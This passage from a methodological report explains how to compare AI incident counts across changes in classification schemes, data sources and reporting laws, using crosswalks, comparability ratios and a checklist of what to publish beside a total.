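| Old category | New categories that share events with it |
|---|---|
| Scams | Fraud |
| Deepfakes | Fraud, fake media |
| Hacking | Cyberattacks |
| Bias | Unfair decisions |
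| Wrong advice | Harmful advice |

This invented case has four groups. Scams and deepfakes together match fraud and fake media together, and the other three categories match one to one. If 2026 had 450 incidents of fraud and 150 of fake media, an analyst could report a rise from 400 to 600, or exactly 50%, without reading any incident reports. However, the combined totals don't show how fraud alone changed.

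Now suppose the new scheme also has a category called "system failures", which includes a few incidents each from deepfakes, hacking, bias and wrong advice. This category connects all four groups, so the total of all incidents is the only figure that can be counted under both schemes. A residual category usually has the same effect, because a few cases from nearly every category end up in "other". In the double-coded sample of 1,000 reports, too, every new category contains some reports from every old one, so the only common group is the whole sample.

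When MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, it spread the old tactic's techniques over five tactics. A strict comparison of tactics across the releases before and after the split has to merge all five. Analysts who have technique codes can avoid this by regrouping the techniques under either release's tactics.

An analyst who knows roughly how many records each link carries can reasonably cut the links with the fewest and state the error. Losing 1% of a category's records has little effect on a trend of 50%. A maintainer can prevent the collapse by dividing the broad category locally so that each part links to only one old category, for example by separating system failures that the old scheme called hacking from those it called bias.

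The method assumes that both schemes cover the same events. Heslin and colleagues grouped the individual codes into broad types, as an earlier study of six European countries recommended, but the total for all opioid-related hospital stays still jumped because the new "unspecified use" codes added stays that no old opioid code covered.

### Reading AI incident totals

A published total for a kind of AI incident depends on four things:

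published total = events × share reported × share the database picks up × share the scheme puts in the category

The factors behind a total's growth multiply. Suppose that published fraud incidents triple. New sources raise the database's coverage by a factor of 1.25, and double coding gives a comparability ratio of 1.2. Together these account for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2 for changes in the number of events and in reporting. Fraud doubled if companies reported the same share of cases as before, but it fell by a third if a new law tripled that share.

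Double coding measures only the last of the four terms. A new reporting duty is the hardest to correct for. California's duty began in January 2026 and New York's begins in January 2027, so a jump in incidents at large developers in either year will be hard to interpret. It would help to compare those developers with companies that the laws don't cover, and to count separately the incidents that the press would have covered anyway, such as deaths. Better detection also raises counts. Sidhu and colleagues report that providers periodically review stored logs for failures that their live filters miss. A company that starts such reviews will report more incidents even if its models behave as before.

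Source coverage is easier to handle, because database maintainers know when each source began. RiskNet draws on Common Crawl's news archive from 2022 to 2025, another archive for 2023 only, and lists of trending topics from 2021 to 2025. Its largest source, the licensed Chinese archive, covers October 2023 to December 2025. A yearly chart of all RiskNet incidents would therefore climb steeply in late 2023 even if the number of actual incidents had not changed. An analyst could count only the incidents that appear in Common Crawl, which covers all of 2022 to 2025, though the sites it collects may have changed. The team's list of more than 100 AI terms for finding articles should also stay the same for every year in the chart.

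Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that AI incidents kept increasing in 2025, partly because of deepfake fraud and the wider use of agents. A rise is very plausible because far more people now use these systems, but the published series are a poor guide to its size. Even a true rise in events would not show that AI systems had become more dangerous to each user.

Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can keep up with technology without "continual revision that breaks comparability over time". Part of the answer is to link the old and new categories, since revision breaks a series only when nobody links them. A maintainer that codes a sample of reports under both versions at each release can revise its categories as often as it can do this coding, provided the old reports contain the facts that the new categories need.

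### Which series document their breaks

US mortality statistics set the standard for reporting trends across a change of categories. They include a comparability ratio, its standard error and an explanation for each major cause of death. Publishers of AI threat and incident series provide much less, although most give readers some warning about the change.

| Series | Break | What the publisher provides | What a trend analyst still needs |
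|---|---|---|---|
| US causes of death | ICD-10 in 1999 | Ratios, errors and reasons for each major cause | Newer ratios where the mix has shifted |
| CWE Top 25 | New methods in 2024 and 2025 | A description of each method, and both counts for CWE-269 | The full ranking under both rules |
| OECD monitor | New models in November 2024 | The date and the steps; a reclassification of older incidents | The share of labels that changed |
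| MIT's incident tracker | Repeated changes to the classifier | A warning about trends, and a plan to reclassify everything | Old and new labels side by side |
| RiskNet | Sources that begin in different years | The years that each source covers | Yearly counts from constant sources |
| AI Incident Database | CSET's first scheme, then its second | Separate labels for each scheme | A ratio between the two |

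MIT describes the trends in its tracker as "indicative" because, among other reasons, reporting is voluntary and the classifier still makes errors. It also notes that its severity scale rates single incidents and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. These warnings give readers reason to be careful but don't show whether a figure is too high or too low.

### What to print beside a total

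A reader needs the following information to compare "600 misuse incidents in 2026" with another total. The entries continue the invented example.

| What to print | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scheme and release | Company risk list, release 4 |
| What counts as an incident | Actual harm only; repeated failures with one cause count once |
| Which date decides the year | Date of the event, not of the report |
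| Sources, with start dates | Public submissions since 2021; news search since 2023 |
| Who or what assigned the category | A named model and prompt version, with human checks on 5% |
| Labels per incident | One |
| Incidents in "other" or not yet coded | 190 and 45 |
| Last change of categories | 1 January 2026 |
| Comparability ratio | 0.80 (standard error 0.04, from 1,000 double-coded reports) |
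| Previous year | 500 as published, 400 on the new definition |
| Date of the data | Export of 15 January 2027 |

The flow table belongs in an appendix or a data file, where analysts can apply its rates to their own counts. Heslin and colleagues mark the change on a chart with a vertical line at its date and a dotted line across the gap, so that nobody reads the jump as part of the trend. They also accept the simpler option of reporting the years before and after the change separately.
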